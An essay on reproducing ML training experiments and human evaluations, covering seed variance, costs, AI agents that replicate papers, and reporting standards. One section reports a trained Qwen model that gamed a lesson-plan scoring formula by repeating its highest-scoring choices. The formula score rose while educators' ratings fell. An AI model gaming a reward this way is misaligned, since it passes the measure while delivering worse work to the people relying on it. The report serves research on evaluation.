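In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) tested whether training on computer code makes a model's activations resemble the brain's responses to English. Parra trained 25 small models, five on simple English stories and five on each of four kinds of code, then measured how well each model's activations predicted recordings of people's brain activity as they read or heard English. The story models did clearly better than the code models on two of the four sets of recordings. In one of these sets, the average correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.122 for the story models and 0.069 for the code models.

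Other researchers can repeat this work at three levels.

1. They can recompute every statistic from the released results. This takes minutes on an ordinary computer.
2. They can run the trained models on the sentences again, which takes a graphics processor (GPU). Parra released only five of the 25 models, one for each kind of text.
3. They can train the models again. Each model takes 10 to 11 hours on one GPU, plus 1.5 to 6 hours to prepare the text. All 25 would take a single GPU about 12 to 18 days, and the results would differ slightly on different hardware.

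Parra didn't keep the training logs for the five released models, so other researchers can test the models but can't fully check how the training went.

In a human study, the first level is a reanalysis. The second level has no real equivalent, because even the same people often change their answers, as returning raters did in the study by Dinkar and colleagues.

Even the third level leaves part of Parra's study untested. The two sets of recordings that showed a difference came from only six and five people. Training all 25 models again would show whether the result depends on the seed, but testing whether it holds for other readers would require recording new people's brain activity.

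### What changing the seed does

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. They spent weeks trying to raise the models' accuracy on 1,000 Greek questions by changing the training data. Then they trained one version of Alibaba's model three times, changing only the random seed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from the data or the training recipe.

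The usual error bar for a test of this size is ±3.4 points, which covers only the chance variation in which questions are on the test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the variation between training runs at about twice that. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, including both sources would widen it to about ±9 for a single run.

They used the formula for the number of participants in a trial to calculate how many training runs a comparison needs, replacing the standard deviation between people with the standard deviation between runs (4.4 points). To have a 90% chance of detecting their largest difference, 6.3 points, they would need about 11 runs of each method. Detecting a difference of 3.2 points with the same probability would take about 40 runs of each, and they couldn't afford either number.

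Three runs also estimate that standard deviation only roughly. Its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting the 6.3-point difference might take as few as three runs of each method or more than 400. Two runs nearly matched and the third went badly, so the variation may come from occasional bad runs rather than steady small differences. In the bad run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

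Two other findings disappeared once the researchers made a fairer comparison. They had selected the 15,607 training examples with the best-structured reasoning and predicted in advance that these would beat a random selection by more than 2 points. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0, respectively. The trained model had also scored 17.5 points lower when it reasoned in Greek than in English, but the English questions were easier. When only the language of the reasoning differed, Greek was 1.4 points ahead, a difference well within chance.

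A 6.9-point gap between two training recipes did hold up, because it came from 15 separately trained models. The models' switch to reasoning in Greek also held up, because it was so large that the seed hardly mattered. Before training, Alibaba's model reasoned in Greek on none of the 1,000 questions. After training, the released models did so on about 98% of the full set.

Extra seeds don't help if the comparison is unfair. More training may improve a model whatever the method, so the baseline should get the same amount. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text and then revise it instead of writing from left to right, extra training with either the ordinary objective or a new one. The data and number of training steps were the same for both. At 0.5 billion parameters, the new objective beat both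 ordinary extra training and the original model on one program-writing test, but left the model worse than the original on another. At 8 billion parameters, the new objective still made the model better at correcting faulty code, but neither kind of extra training made it better than the original at writing programs. Testing only the small model would not have shown that the gain in writing programs depended on model size.

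### One paper with both kinds of experiment

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz combined a training experiment with a human study in *The learner who does not learn* (2026). They wrote a formula that scores lesson plans from −1 to 1 and used it to train a model, Qwen3-32B. On the 30 cases they most wanted to improve, the average score rose from 0.05 for the original plans to 0.42. But when 31 people with education degrees rated the plans, the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. The formula scored each of a plan's five activities separately, so the model had learned to repeat the highest-scoring choices in all five.

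The researchers trained each version of the model once and didn't fix the random seed, so nobody can reproduce a run exactly from the published settings. But they released the adapters, the small sets of extra weights that the training produced, so anyone can add these to the original model and rerun the analyses. One run per version is too few to show which version is slightly better, but it is enough for the main finding, because four separately trained versions repeated their choices in every case tested. Each of the four took about two to three hours to train.

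The human part would take much longer to repeat. Educators rated the plans in two rounds several weeks apart, and only 31 of the 51 educators invited completed both. As a result, each plan had 4 to 11 raters instead of the intended 10 to 13.

An exact repeat would also keep two flaws. First, the plans in the first round came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and those in the second from the trained Qwen model, but nobody rated plans from Qwen before its training. The two models' plans scored similarly on the formula, so the change of model probably didn't cause the fall in ratings, but educators disagreed with the formula's scores, so similar scores aren't strong evidence of equal quality. Second, the trained model described its choices in stock phrases that hardly mentioned the learner, which may explain some of the fall. A better repeat would add plans from the untrained model and give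 the repetitive plans descriptions that suit the learner.

### Which kind is easier to repeat?

Training papers usually come with more of the material needed to repeat them than human evaluations do. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to check papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 687 papers whose materials the agent could verify, 77% had released both code and data. Fewer than 5% of the human evaluations that ReproHum examined gave enough public information for a repeat. The two figures measure different things, though, because released code may not work. Training papers may therefore be harder to repeat than researchers often assume.

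Researchers in language technology and machine learning often have trouble repeating earlier work. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 149 of them. Of the 120 who had tried to repeat other people's research, 103 had trouble running something they needed, such as code or a model, and 57 lacked computing power. Only 42% usually or always got broadly the same results. Even among the 82 who had tried to repeat their own work, 36 had trouble running it.

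Repeating a human evaluation raises different problems from repeating a training experiment. Of the 108 surveyed researchers who had run a human evaluation, 36 had tried to repeat one. (The paper's text gives this as two thirds, but its chart and follow-up questions show that it was one third.) Of those who had tried, 26 had trouble getting full details of the original, 22 found some of its conditions impossible to recreate, and 19 had trouble recruiting participants. Respondents may be unusually interested in the subject, since many work on evaluation.

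A small training experiment and a small human study cost about the same. Salunkhe and colleagues price an hour on an H100, a powerful GPU, at $2. At that rate, retraining all of Parra's models would cost at most $850, and Parra used a slower GPU that should be cheaper to rent. The Wavelength study cost around $1,270. A study that paid 100 people $15 an hour for half an hour each would cost $750 before platform fees.

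The costs differ more for larger experiments. Most universities could pay for a study of 100 members of the public, but few could pay to train a leading language model even once, let alone with 11 seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and still couldn't afford the runs they needed to compare their methods. Human studies become expensive when they need specialists or last for months, but they rarely cost as much as training a leading model.

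Rerunning released code on a released model can confirm the reported score, but it can't show whether the method would work again with another seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could have released any one of their three models, and everyone who tested it would have got that model's score. A repeat of a human study has to collect new answers, so it always tests whether the result extends beyond the original ones. It is therefore less likely to match the original, but a match is stronger evidence for the claim.

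### AI agents that repeat papers

AI agents are making it cheaper to repeat training experiments. In PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code and get partial credit for each piece they complete. The best agent in the original tests averaged 21.0%. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* leaderboard now lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 at 63.5%. It is the only model listed, and it's unclear whether it was tested on the full benchmark, but the 21.0% score is clearly out of date. On CORE-Bench, an easier test in which agents rerun code that is known to work, recent models have little room left to improve.

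Salunkhe and colleagues set a stricter test that doesn't count partial credit as success. For each of 100 papers, they chose one result in advance, usually from the cheapest experiment that supports the main claim. An agent succeeds only if it runs an experiment itself and gets close enough to that result. Four agents each had one attempt at every paper.

| What the authors released | Share of the 687 papers | Best agent's success rate |
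|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data | 44% | 27% |
| No code, but the data are public | 13% | 15% |

(The other 10% were papers without experiments or with materials that nobody could get.)

Weighting the success rates by how common each case is gives an overall rate of about 30%. That figure covers only experiments that need 96 hours or less on an H100. On the other hand, the best agents available would probably do better, because none of the four agents used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In one long-running project that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, people reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code.

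The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Lack of computing time wasn't the main problem, since failed attempts used only 29% of their allowance on average. An agent that compared its early results with the paper might have caught some of these errors in the time it had left.

Agents are also good at reanalysing studies of people. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write the analysis code for 48 papers in economics and political science, given the original data and a description of the methods but not the original code or results. For the best three agents, 85% to 91% of the estimated effects had the same sign as in the original. More than 80% of the estimates from the best agent, which used GPT-5.4, were within 1.96 original standard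 errors of the original estimates. People had already confirmed that all 48 papers were reproducible, so agents would probably match fewer results in an unselected set.

Most of the mismatches the team traced came from papers that left out or misdescribed a step. Before publishing any human study, researchers could therefore check their methods section by giving it to an agent with the data and seeing whether the agent gets the same results. If it doesn't, the description may be incomplete.

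An agent can rebuild a human study's survey pages, rerun its statistics, and find arithmetic errors like the two impossible CV* values in Dinkar and colleagues' paper. Someone still has to get ethical approval, pay participants and wait for their answers. Simulated users would avoid the wait, but they were a poor substitute for real people in the medical-advice trial. As agents improve, training papers will probably become much cheaper to check, while human studies will become cheaper only to prepare and analyze.

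### When the model is gone

Both kinds of research can depend on a closed model, whose weights only the company has. The company can change or withdraw the model at any time. In the survey by Thomson and colleagues, 17 of the 36 researchers who had tried to repeat a human evaluation found that tools or other resources were no longer available. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tested a preview of Gemini, and companies often replace previews within months.

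If participants only read and rated texts, and the researchers saved those texts, other people can rate them years later without the model. Researchers can also apply a new scoring function to saved outputs. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz did this when they suspected that they had been wrong to assume in their formula that the learner never makes progress. They rescored the plans assuming that the learner improves from one activity to the next, and the trained model's advantage over the original plans shrank from 0.37 to 0.07.

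Saved outputs are less useful if participants talked to the model. In the medical-advice trial, a new participant would describe the sudden headache in different words, and researchers couldn't tell from the old transcripts how GPT-4o would have replied. They could reanalyse the original conversations, or show them to new people and ask what they would do next, but they couldn't run the trial again without the model. If they used a newer model and got a different result, they wouldn't know whether the model or the participants caused the difference.

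If a human study includes a model with downloadable weights, later researchers can use the same model as a baseline. The medical-advice trial included Llama 3, which anyone can still run, so a repeat could give Llama 3 to one group and a current model to another. If the Llama 3 group did about as well as before, a better result in the other group would probably be due to the newer model.

Researchers can reuse a transcript only if it includes the exact model version, the date, the settings, any hidden instructions, and every reply, including refusals and error messages. People may reveal private information when they talk to a chatbot, so researchers should ask participants before the study starts for permission to share their conversations.

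### What to publish

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan for a study before collecting any data. For a human study, the plan should cover the main question, the scoring function, the number of participants and the rules for excluding people. Researchers can also preregister training experiments. Kirouane and Petrocheilos registered targets before a second stage of training, which was partly meant to make the model reason in English when a user asked it to. The model did so 9.1 percentage points more often, which would have looked like a success if they hadn't set a higher target in advance.

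ReproHum's labs fill in the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a form by Shimorina and Belz with questions about the texts, raters, task and analysis. It addresses the most common problem in the survey, missing details about the original study. A form can still omit something that turns out to matter, such as the page layout, so researchers should also publish the questionnaire as participants saw it.

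The 28 criteria in the *STREAM (ChemBio)* reporting standard are mainly for benchmarks. They include the exact version of the model, whether the public can use that version, which safeguards were on, and how many times the developer ran the test. A report can meet every criterion and still describe a poor test, because the standard covers only reporting.

The standard's advice on human studies is provisional and appears in an appendix. It recommends reporting how researchers chose the task, how much experience and training participants had with AI, and what stopped the control group from using it. For anything else, it refers researchers to older resources, such as the public registries for trials and surveys, the SPIRIT guidelines for medical trial plans, and the CONSORT guidelines for trial results.

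A human study should therefore publish:

- the registered plan, with any later changes
- the texts or full conversations, with details of the model
- the instructions and survey pages
- each person's answers, without names or other identifying details
- the analysis code and a completed HEDS form

A training paper should publish:

- the code, the training data and the versions of all software
- the trained model from every seed
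- the score of every run, including bad ones
- a baseline that had the same data and amount of training
- the model's answers to the test questions
- the hardware and computing time, which Salunkhe and colleagues could take directly from only 20 of their 100 papers

The hospital that trained its own model would need both lists, but privacy rules might prevent it from publishing its letters. *STREAM* has developers show dangerous details to an independent organisation, which confirms in the published report that it has seen them. That would also work here. The hospital could let another hospital inspect the real letters, and it could publish invented ones for everyone else to use in testing.
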